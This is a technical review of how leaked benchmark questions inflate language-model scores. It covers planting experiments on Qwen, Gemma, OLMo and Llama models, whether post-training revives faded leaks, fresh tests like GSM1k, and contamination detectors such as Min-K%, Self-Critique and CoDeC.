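Lambert and colleagues saw only small drops in performance after several rounds of removing benchmark overlap from their training mix. Those drops could overstate the effect of the leaks, since removing good training examples can also lower a score, or understate it, since an n-gram search misses most rewordings.

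A matching prompt also doesn't mean that the model trained on the right answer. The 8-gram rule ignores responses, and in a chat log the response came from a chatbot and may be wrong. In the baker example, the answer to the test question is 252 loaves, but the answer to the near-copy with 15 loaves is 315. A model that had memorised 315 would get the test question wrong, though the near-copy could still help by teaching the method.

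Outside researchers can't search data that a developer keeps private. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. For such models, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own search or look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour.

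## Experiments that plant test questions in the training data

Researchers can measure how much leaked test questions raise a model's score by planting some in its training data and comparing its score with that of a model trained without them. Questions planted in instruction data have raised scores by between less than a point and more than 80 points. Questions planted in pre-training data often seem to lose their effect as the model trains on other text. In small models, however, some of the effect has come back after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data.

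### Early experiments with very large leaks

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions. A language model paraphrased each question until an automatic search no longer matched it to the original. For example, "lay 16 eggs per day" in a GSM8K problem about ducks became "produce 16 eggs each day". The table gives the scores in per cent.

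| Model | Benchmark | Original model | Trained on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on the unaltered test questions gave 100% on all three benchmarks, so rewording preserved much of the effect while hiding the leak from an n-gram search. Even a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options raised Llama-2-7B's score to 74.3%. But training made 16 passes over the MMLU data, which is closer to deliberate cheating than to an accidental leak.

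In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of leaks in four models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Training Llama-2-7B on the benchmarks' training questions, in the format of the test prompts, raised its MMLU score from 43% to 56%. Adding the test questions raised it to 96%. On GSM8K, the same steps raised the score from 13% to 30% and then to only 38%, so most of that gain came from the first step. Adding the test questions probably helped less on GSM8K because reproducing a whole worked solution is harder than recalling a letter.

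This kind of training can also damage other skills. After Llama-2-7B trained only on the benchmarks' training sets, its pass@10 score on HumanEval fell from 26.8% to 8.5%. Instruction tuning on code then raised it to 20.7%, while a copy without the benchmark training reached 28.7%.

### Test questions mixed into instruction data

More recent experiments mix the test questions with ordinary instructions, as might happen in an accidental leak. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, did this with ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They mixed three copies of a benchmark with 20,000 examples from the OpenOrca instruction dataset and trained each model on the mixture for one pass. In a harsher version, they trained the models on the benchmark alone for three passes.

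The table gives the gains in percentage points. RepliQA asks about fictional entities, so a model can't have learned the answers elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Mixed data, average gain | Mixed data, smallest and largest gain | Benchmark alone, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 5.2 | 0.9 to 9.6 | 11.2 |
| MMLU (20 subjects) | 6.9 | 2.3 to 15.6 | 8.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 0.8 to 37.1 | 17.7 |
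| TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 4.2 to 30.2 | 29.6 |
| RepliQA | 26.5 | 0.8 to 83.1 | 38.4 |

Each question appears three times in both versions, so the ordinary instructions seem to have reduced the leak's effect. The effect also varies a lot between models, and model size doesn't explain the variation well. With the mixed data, Yi-1.5-34B gained 83 points on RepliQA and Llama-3.1-8B gained 54, while Falcon3-10B gained less than one.

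These figures compare each model before and after training and include no version trained on OpenOrca alone, so some of the gains may come from learning the answer format. Qwen2.5-32B gained 16.5 points on GSM8K in the harsher version, so it can't have started above 83.5%, which is low for a model of its size on grade-school maths. The leak was also large, with GSM8K copies making up about 17% of the mixed training examples. By comparison, the matches NVIDIA removed from its post-training data were about 0.09% of the samples.

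In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained two instruction-tuned models, first by supervised tuning on a stronger model's solutions and then by reinforcement learning. In some runs, they planted half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks in the training data. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

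| Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| With test questions | None | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| With test questions | Clean | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| Clean | With test questions | 39.7 | 37.6 |

Planting test questions in the supervised stage added 8.8 points to Qwen's score and 7.4 to Llama's. The leads were still 5.0 and 6.3 points after reinforcement learning without the planted questions, which also made the leak harder to detect. Planting questions only in the reinforcement learning stage had little effect, perhaps because the model then gets no solution to copy. This stage was also brief, so a longer run might have had more effect.

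Reworded questions can raise scores on the rest of the benchmark too. Spiesberger and colleagues took half of MuSR's 250 questions and wrote four variants of each with a similar logical structure. They put these 500 variants into a set of 10,000 instruction examples and tuned three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the set for ten passes. Four variants per question matched their estimate of how often equivalents of an MBPP exercise occur in real data, but over ten passes the models were trained on variants of each question 40 times.

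Compared with models tuned on clean data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the planted half of the questions and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, the leads were 16.9 and 11.4 points, which raised the whole score by about 14 points. The formula s × d, which counts only the leaked questions, would predict a rise of only about 8. Part of Olmo 3's lead on the other half arose because the clean model's score there fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

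Spiesberger and colleagues also tuned Olmo 3's instruction-tuned version on half of MBPP. Training on exact copies of the exercises raised its accuracy by 16.6 points on those exercises but by only 2.4 on the others. Training on reworded versions raised it by 8.7 points on those exercises and 7.2 on the others, and raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The exact copies seem to have mostly taught the model particular answers, while the reworded ones seem to have also taught it something about programming.

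### Planted questions that fade during pre-training

The other approach is to plant the questions in pre-training and follow their effect through later training. *Data Contamination* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The researchers planted labelled test examples in its pre-training data and then fine-tuned it on a clean training set. They compared its accuracy on planted and unplanted examples before and after fine-tuning, because a model can store an answer without being able to use it for the task.

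In later experiments with larger models, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted benchmark questions at one point in the pre-training of two OLMo models. The effect of these questions shrank considerably as training continued. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter model to forget the same amount, which matches the ratio of their sizes.

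*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar test with an OLMo 2 model. The researchers planted questions from seven benchmarks between 4 and 144 times each, and again found significant forgetting. These results suggest that an early leak is fairly harmless for a base model, though post-training could change that.

### Five copies in Qwen and Gemma models

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pre-training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. They trained two versions of each model on 25 billion tokens, one with clean data and one with contaminated data. The contaminated data included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. Each contaminated model trained on about 23 billion more tokens after the last test questions.

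They then post-trained the clean and contaminated versions in the same way, using only the benchmarks' training questions. One experiment used supervised tuning, and another used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average over several answers to the same question. They kept the number of training steps about the same.

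The GSM8K score of the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-1.5B jumped when the test questions appeared in the training data, then fell back to the clean version's level. The jump on MBPP was larger, but it also faded. By the end of pre-training, the contaminated models had no consistent advantage.

The gap returned after post-training and was above 2 points in every reported case except Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised tuning on GSM8K. That model's gap reached 4 points after GRPO. In the other models, supervised tuning produced a larger gap than GRPO. For MBPP, Kocyigit and Yildirim reported only the larger models because the smaller models' coding scores were too noisy.

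They conclude that continued pre-training had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. The whole test set leaked, so s in the inflation formula is 1 and the gap is a direct estimate of d. The gap is much smaller than most of the gains from planting questions in instruction data, as expected after so much other training.

### The contamination-gap difference

Test questions are also good training data, so planting them might make a model better at maths in general. To check this, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested the same models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that they had not planted. They defined the contamination-gap difference as

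D = (GSM8K, contaminated − GSM8K, clean) − (GSM-Plus, contaminated − GSM-Plus, clean).

Suppose that after supervised tuning, the clean version scores 60.0% on GSM8K and the contaminated one 63.5%, while their GSM-Plus scores are 42.0% and 42.5%. Then D = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 points, and nearly all of the contaminated version's advantage is limited to the leaked test. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the scores are 61.0% and 64.0% on GSM8K, and 43.0% and 45.0% on GSM-Plus. D is now 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, because most of the advantage carries over. (All these scores are invented.)

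A small D only means that the extra points partly reflect a skill the model can use on other problems. It doesn't make the GSM8K score fair. In the second case, the leak still raises the score by 3 points, which would put a competitor without the leak at a disadvantage.

### Why supervised tuning and reinforcement learning differ

The actual results followed the same pattern as this example. Supervised tuning widened the gap on GSM8K and MBPP but hardly changed it on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. GRPO widened it on all four, though less on GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO drew more general reasoning patterns out of the planted material.

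This is plausible given how the two methods train a model. Supervised tuning teaches the model to reproduce the reference solutions to GSM8K's training questions. The planted test solutions come from the same benchmark and have the same style, so tuning should make them easier to reproduce too, although a stored solution helps only with its own question.

GRPO mostly rewards correct answers and a readable format, not matching a reference solution. The test questions don't appear at this stage, so the model gets no reward for recalling a planted answer. It does get rewarded for using methods that solve many training questions. If the planted solutions had made such methods a little more likely, GRPO could strengthen them and improve the score on new problems too.

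A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The planted questions, the supervised tuning and the evaluation all used the same plain format, with "Let's think step by step" after the question, while GRPO used a chat prompt that asked for the reasoning and answer in separate tags. Supervised tuning may have brought back more of the leaked answers just because it used the same format as the planted questions. Swapping the two prompts would test this.

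GSM-Plus is also a weak test of general skill, since a memorised solution to a GSM8K problem may help with an altered version of the same problem. The gain on HumanEval is better evidence of general skill, because HumanEval problems are not edited copies of MBPP exercises.

### How certain the returning gap is

Kocyigit and Yildirim give 95% confidence intervals for the gaps. With both versions near 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the interval extends on each side by

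1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,319) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.

A gap of 2 points is therefore well within the range of chance, and a gap of 4 points is barely outside it. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a narrower interval. The gaps are also in the same direction across several models and two benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single gap.

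However, the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Two clean models trained with different random seeds could also differ by a point or two. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether the leak caused the gap, but it would multiply the training compute, and each run already needs 25 billion tokens.

The evidence on model size is even weaker. Kocyigit and Yildirim report that D grew with size after pre-training and supervised tuning, but shrank after GRPO and sometimes became negative. They tested only two sizes in each family, and D combines the errors of four scores, so extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger would be a guess. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version of *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* doesn't include this finding.

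The models were also unusual for base models because about 26% of their extra pre-training data came from OpenMath-Instruct, a maths dataset in instruction style. Kocyigit and Yildirim included such task-specific data because web text alone had badly hurt the models' maths and coding scores. The "base" scores therefore already reflect a lot of training on the test task, and the gap might fade or return differently with ordinary web text.

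It also isn't entirely clear which models they started from. The main text says they used versions without instruction tuning, but the appendix lists instruction-tuned versions for the GRPO training. If the appendix is right, part of the experiment shows a leak returning in models that had already been through post-training.

### When clean tuning weakens a leak

Tuning on clean data doesn't always favour the contaminated model. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models' scores stayed close to those of clean models up to about 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100.

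They then tuned the models on MATH's training questions and measured the loss on the test solutions, which is lower when a model gives those solutions a higher probability. Tuning reduced the loss in models trained on fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and increased it above 10. The heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems. On altered problems that the models had never seen, tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 conditions.

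This conflicts with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result less than it seems to. They used five copies, which is within the range where tuning also helped in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. The timing also differed. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the copies in throughout pre-training, so the solutions were still recent training data when tuning began, and tuning could remove a large advantage. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the visible advantage had already faded, so it could hardly shrink further.

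Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model's loss before and after tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the accuracy of contaminated and clean models. A contaminated model can get worse during tuning and still score higher than a clean one.

Contamination affects scores most at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. In Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, because one randomly sampled token can make the model depart from a memorised solution. With little contamination, the score only halved.

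### Base models that look clean

If Kocyigit and Yildirim's result holds more widely, a base model's score can show no sign of contamination even though the tuned version scores higher because of it. Suppose tuning raises an uncontaminated model's score from 50% to 60%, and a contaminated model's from 50% to 63%. Someone who sees only the contaminated model's scores will credit tuning with all 13 points, although 3 come from test questions in the pre-training data. Searching the instruction data would not reveal those questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore recommend checking for contamination after post-training as well as before it.

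A leak whose effect returns as a gain of 2 to 4 points could explain small score differences between released base and tuned models. For example, tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 2.7 points, although the base model already scored above 90% and had less room to gain. An effect that small could not explain most of a 38-point rise like Gemma3-4B's, unless leaks have a much larger effect in practice than they did in this experiment.

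Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be a real case of post-training bringing out a leak. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic graders, reports that the model's Math-500 score rose 21.4 points even with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The review gives two possible causes, memorised answers and a tendency to reason in code that a detail of the training method may have amplified, and treats the question as open.

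Two other results fit the memorisation account. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains when they gave the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same training, possibly because its earlier post-training had already brought out what the base model knew. Yan and colleagues found similar but weaker signs of memorised answers in Qwen3-8B, and none in the Llama and OLMo models they used as controls. Since nobody planted these questions, there is no version of the same model trained without them to compare with.

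Some base models show a leak without any tuning. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models a few questions from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some wrote out other test questions in full, with their options and answers. This is strong evidence of a leak, but a base model that produces no test questions may still have trained on them.

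## New and altered test questions, and detectors of memorised ones

When a developer keeps its training data private, outside researchers have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, for example by writing new questions and checking whether the score falls. Researchers have found convincing signs of memorised questions this way, most clearly in base models. They have not shown that tuned models' scores are generally more inflated than those of their base versions, partly because several common detectors work poorly after post-training.

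### GSM1k, a second version of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that closely imitate GSM8K. If the two tests are equally hard, a model that scores higher on GSM8K has probably benefited from that test's questions being public.

The researchers showed annotators three GSM8K problems and asked them to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Nobody used a language model to write the problems. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. This check and a quality audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

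Several checks suggest that GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. When annotators tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

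A small drop in one model's score may be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points for a model that gets 70% right on both tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore give more weight to patterns across a whole model family.

They also measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to lose more points on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. Instruction tuning moved Mixtral-8x22B from the lowest probability of any model to the highest, yet the base and tuned versions had similar drops.

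Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the correct solutions leaked through its reward model. They add that training on the test task, for example by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on a benchmark, can also produce such drops.

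### Difficulty, form and memory

A score can also fall on new questions because they are harder or their form is less familiar. This is a particular problem for altered tests, which change the numbers or conditions in existing questions. Lambert points out that a large drop on such a test does not confirm contamination, since the model may have been trained for one format.

The best control is a model that cannot have memorised the original questions. If it scores 5 points lower on the new test than on the original, the new test is probably about 5 points harder, and only a larger drop in another model needs another explanation. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were the controls for GSM1k, although they could solve few of the problems.

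To find out whether tuning adds inflation, the natural control is the base version:

extra inflation = (old test, tuned − new test, tuned) − (old test, base − new test, base).

In an invented example, a base model scores 60% on the old test and 57% on the new one, while its tuned version scores 80% and 72%. The tuned version loses 8 points and the base version 3, so 5 points of the gain from tuning did not carry over to the new test. That extra loss could still come from practice with the old test's format. The calculation has the same form as the contamination-gap difference for planted questions, where GSM-Plus was the new test. It can't be done with the Math-Perturb results for released models, because they leave out the base versions' drops.

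### Base and tuned models on newer maths tests

Wu and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on old and new maths problems. The table gives their average percentage accuracy over 16 answers per question, with plain-text prompts. The LiveMathBench questions date from May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned |
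|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 68.5 | 81.8 | 66.2 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 39.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Tuning added 13 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Math-500 but only 1.4 on LiveMathBench. This gap is weaker evidence of inflation after allowing for difficulty, because the gain relative to the base score was 19% on Math-500 and 15% on LiveMathBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, the relative gain was larger on LiveMathBench. LiveMathBench has only 100 questions, so the gains there amount to one or two questions for each model.

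The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests are a closer match. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.5 points lower on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while its tuned version scored 1.9 points lower. In the Qwen2.5-7B pair, the tuned version's score fell slightly more than the base version's. Tuned Llama's score also fell, by 5 points, although the model showed little sign of memorised answers in other tests. The 2025 problems may therefore have been harder for these models.

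These differences depend on how the models generate their answers. When Wu and colleagues took only the most probable token at each step, the two Qwen base models together solved six problems from 2024 and six from 2025, while the tuned versions solved ten and four. By that measure, the tuned versions' scores look more inflated. Neither result is reliable, because each contest has only 30 questions.

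### How Qwen completes truncated questions

Cutting a question short gives more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the opening of a Math-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

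Given the first 60% of each Math-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Neither model reproduced any on LiveMathBench. The Math-500 questions were almost certainly in Qwen's training data. Knowing a lot of maths might help a model guess how a question ends, but it would hardly produce the exact wording about half the time on one test and never on the other.

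The next table shows how often, in per cent, models answered Math-500 questions correctly after seeing only the first 40% of each question and after seeing all of it.

| Model | First 40%, base | First 40%, tuned | Whole question, base | Whole question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.2 | 16.0 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.4 | 15.2 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 |
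| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 8.2 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.8 | 11.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 43.6 |

Some correct answers are lucky, because the program checks only the final number. Tuned Llama's score of 7.4% gives a rough idea of how many. All the Qwen base models score well above that, but the tuned Qwen3 models score close to it. The tuned Qwen3 models are also much worse than their base versions at completing the questions. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen3-14B base model reproduced the rest exactly 43.6% of the time, while its tuned version did so 7.4% of the time.

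The tuned models may have forgotten some of the questions. But tuning also trains them to respond to users, so they may answer the fragment instead of continuing it. A tuned model that fails to complete a question could still recall the answer when given the whole question.

### Why random rewards raised Qwen's score

The dispute over Qwen2.5 began when reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards raised its Math-500 score. Wu and colleagues argue that the training brought out memorised answers. The other main explanations are that Qwen is good enough at maths to benefit from almost any training, that it only had to adapt to the prompt format, and that the training strengthened its tendency to reason in code.

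The first alternative fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' results on the arithmetic problems they generated. If strong maths ability were enough for random rewards to help, they should have helped there too, but they produced no reliable gain. The comparison isn't perfect, because these problems are long calculations with decimal answers, unlike the varied problems in Math-500.

The format explanation has considerable support, since most of the gain in Wu and colleagues' own runs only made up for the drop caused by the chat template. The template alone lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Math-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6%.

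They also explain how random rewards can change a model at all. GRPO limits how far training should move each token's probability in one update, typically to between 80% and 120% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. If random changes carry the probability past either limit, later steps tend to push it back, so it changes little overall. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token's probability tends to rise.

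Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers, which could be a memorised answer or a habit such as writing code, so the mechanism doesn't settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues found that responses before and after random-reward training overlapped much more on Math-500 than on the five-step arithmetic problems (0.60 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). They interpret this as recall, though familiar solution methods could also produce some of the overlap.

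Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the correct answers. The results suggested that Qwen retrieves stored answers in layers 18 to 20, while the same procedure had almost no effect in Llama. They could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular units. However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and some of those answers may have changed because of the format.

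The truncated questions are strong evidence that Qwen had seen Math-500, but they don't show how much of the gain from random rewards came from recall. Lambert thinks it is impossible to prove exactly why these base models behave as they do, and suggests they may have trained on near-copies of the questions with different numbers.

### Comparing clean and contaminated items

Another approach is to separate benchmark questions that appear online from those that don't. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for each question together with its correct answer. They checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pre-training. By this method, 29% of MMLU, 12% of HellaSwag and 46% of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, had leaked.

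Comparing two models on C-Eval is one way to control for question difficulty. Yi-6B, which had trained on Chinese text, scored 14 points higher on questions that had leaked with their answers than on clean ones. Mistral 7B, which Li and colleagues treat as an English model, scored 1 point lower on the leaked questions, so they were probably not much easier in themselves.

Li and colleagues report that Llama 2's chat versions gained about as much from contaminated questions as the base versions did. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the score on questions that had leaked with their answers and the score on clean questions.

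| Model | HellaSwag, base | HellaSwag, chat | ARC, base | ARC, chat | MMLU, base | MMLU, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +4.4 | +8.7 | +3.6 | +13.0 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | −2.5 | +7.6 | −0.5 | +14.4 | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | +7.3 | +7.7 | +11.1 | +2.7 | +3.3 | +0.7 |

The numbers support that conclusion only loosely. The two versions match well on HellaSwag at 70 billion parameters, but the ARC differences vary a lot. The ARC scores on leaked questions are multiples of 1/60 for the base models and 1/52 for the chat models, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested them on different sets of questions. A score based on 52 questions has a margin of error of up to 14 points. In the appendix, one of the HellaSwag results is reversed, and the 70B base model scores 1.5 points lower on leaked questions.

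Mistral 7B and its tuned version allow a better comparison, since their ARC scores are consistent with both having answered the same 52 questions. The base version gained 10.5 points on leaked ARC questions and the tuned version 11.5. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the base version gained 2.7 points and the tuned version 2.4.

A leak in the pre-training data, which both versions share, would probably produce similar gains in both. The search covered only web pages, so it could not reveal a leak in private instruction data.

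### Detectors based on probability

Most contamination detectors rely on the fact that training raises the probability of the training text. The simplest measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text predictable, but ordinary text can be predictable too. Min-K% therefore averages only the least probable tokens, on the theory that memorised text contains few surprises.

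Suppose a new ten-token sentence has eight tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 and two with −6, while every token in a memorised sentence has −1.6. Both sentences average −1.6, so they have the same perplexity. The two least probable tokens average −6 in the new sentence and −1.6 in the memorised one, so Min-K% can distinguish them.

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random leaked item above a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

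Post-training weakens these tests. Supervised tuning usually trains only on the response, so it may not make the question more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning rewards the model's own responses, so a leaked item need not have an unusually high probability afterwards.

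Tuning can also make a clean model look contaminated. *LNE-Blocking* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) measures contamination by the average entropy of a model's output, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token at each step. But post-training often lowers entropy in general. Tao and colleagues found low entropy after reinforcement learning even on questions the model had not trained on. A threshold chosen for a base model could therefore flag its tuned version by mistake.

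### Self-Critique

Tao and colleagues designed a detector called Self-Critique for questions that a model trained on during reinforcement learning. The model first gives its most probable response to a question. The evaluator then shows it that response and asks for a different solution. A model that trained on the question should be less likely to depart from its usual line of reasoning.

For each token, the program calculates the entropy

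H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible next tokens. This gives one list of entropies for each response. The detector's score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, multiplied by the length of the shorter response divided by that of the longer. With a similarity of 0.9 and responses of 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Higher scores suggest contamination.

To test it, the researchers planted half the questions from AIME 2024 and 2025 in the reinforcement learning data of instruction-tuned models, and did a similar test with two kinds of logic puzzle. The table gives the average AUC over the four tests.

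| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recall (adds unrelated text first) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The older detectors were close to chance. Self-Critique did better but still ranked 30% of the pairs wrongly for Qwen and 36% for DeepSeek. The AIME results are also uncertain, because each test compares only 15 planted questions with 15 clean ones. In 95% of such tests, a detector guessing at random would have an AUC between about 0.29 and 0.71. Self-Critique's AUC for Qwen was 0.72 on both contests, just above that range. Its scores of 0.66 and 0.67 on the logic puzzles make it less likely that the AIME results were luck.

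A leak during pre-training can also make a later leak harder to detect. When Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test questions in a small Qwen model's reinforcement learning data, Self-Critique worked much better on questions with little sign of a pre-training leak. An auditor of a released model would seldom know which stage a leak came from.

### Detecting contamination with examples from the same dataset

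Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, judge a whole dataset instead of single questions. Their method, CoDeC, measures how probable the model finds an item alone and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The extra item usually helps with a new dataset, because it shows the model the style. With a dataset from the training data, it adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. CoDeC's score is

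S = (number of items that become less probable) / (number of items).

If 850 of 1,000 questions become less probable, the score is 85%. Most new datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same data. They treat anything above 80% as a warning.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from new ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for the average log-probability. CoDeC's AUC isn't comparable with Self-Critique's because recognising a whole dataset is much easier than recognising one question. Many of the training datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia or code, which should also be easier to detect than a few copies of a benchmark.

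Fine-tuning on a dataset raised its CoDeC score above 90% in all four models tested, so CoDeC can detect at least some leaks that happen after pre-training. However, fine-tuning on part of MMLU also gave high scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. A high score could therefore come from either contamination or legitimate use of a benchmark's training questions, which are common in instruction data. Different formatting can lower the score even for training data, so a plain-text check might miss questions that the model saw inside a chat template.

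Zawalski and colleagues then tested more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks. Most scored well below the warning level, and variants within a family tended to score similarly. This is some evidence against large leaks that affect only the tuned versions, at least among these models.

### Whether tuned versions are more inflated

The two Mixtral models' scores fell by similar amounts, and the two Mistral models' scores rose by similar amounts, which suggests that tuned models' scores are not usually much more inflated than those of their base versions. Base models show clearer signs of memorisation when given truncated questions, but tuning probably reduces those signs faster than it reduces the advantage memorisation gives.

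Benchmark questions leaked into the tuning data can still raise scores substantially. Wang and colleagues further tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. That model averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for one tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On a set of university-level science problems, it scored 44.5%, against 37.5% for a model tuned on 1.2 million clean examples. Later reinforcement learning on clean data can hide such a leak from detectors while preserving much of the gain, so a clean result from a detector is weak evidence that a released model's tuning data were clean.

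A new test given to both versions would avoid this problem, but it would have to be large. The extra inflation from tuning depends on four scores. If each is near 70% and their errors are independent, measuring it to within 3 points requires about

4 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 3,600

questions in both the old test and the new one, three times as many as GSM1k has. Comparing the two versions question by question might reduce that number somewhat. A contest as short as AIME could reveal only a very large difference.
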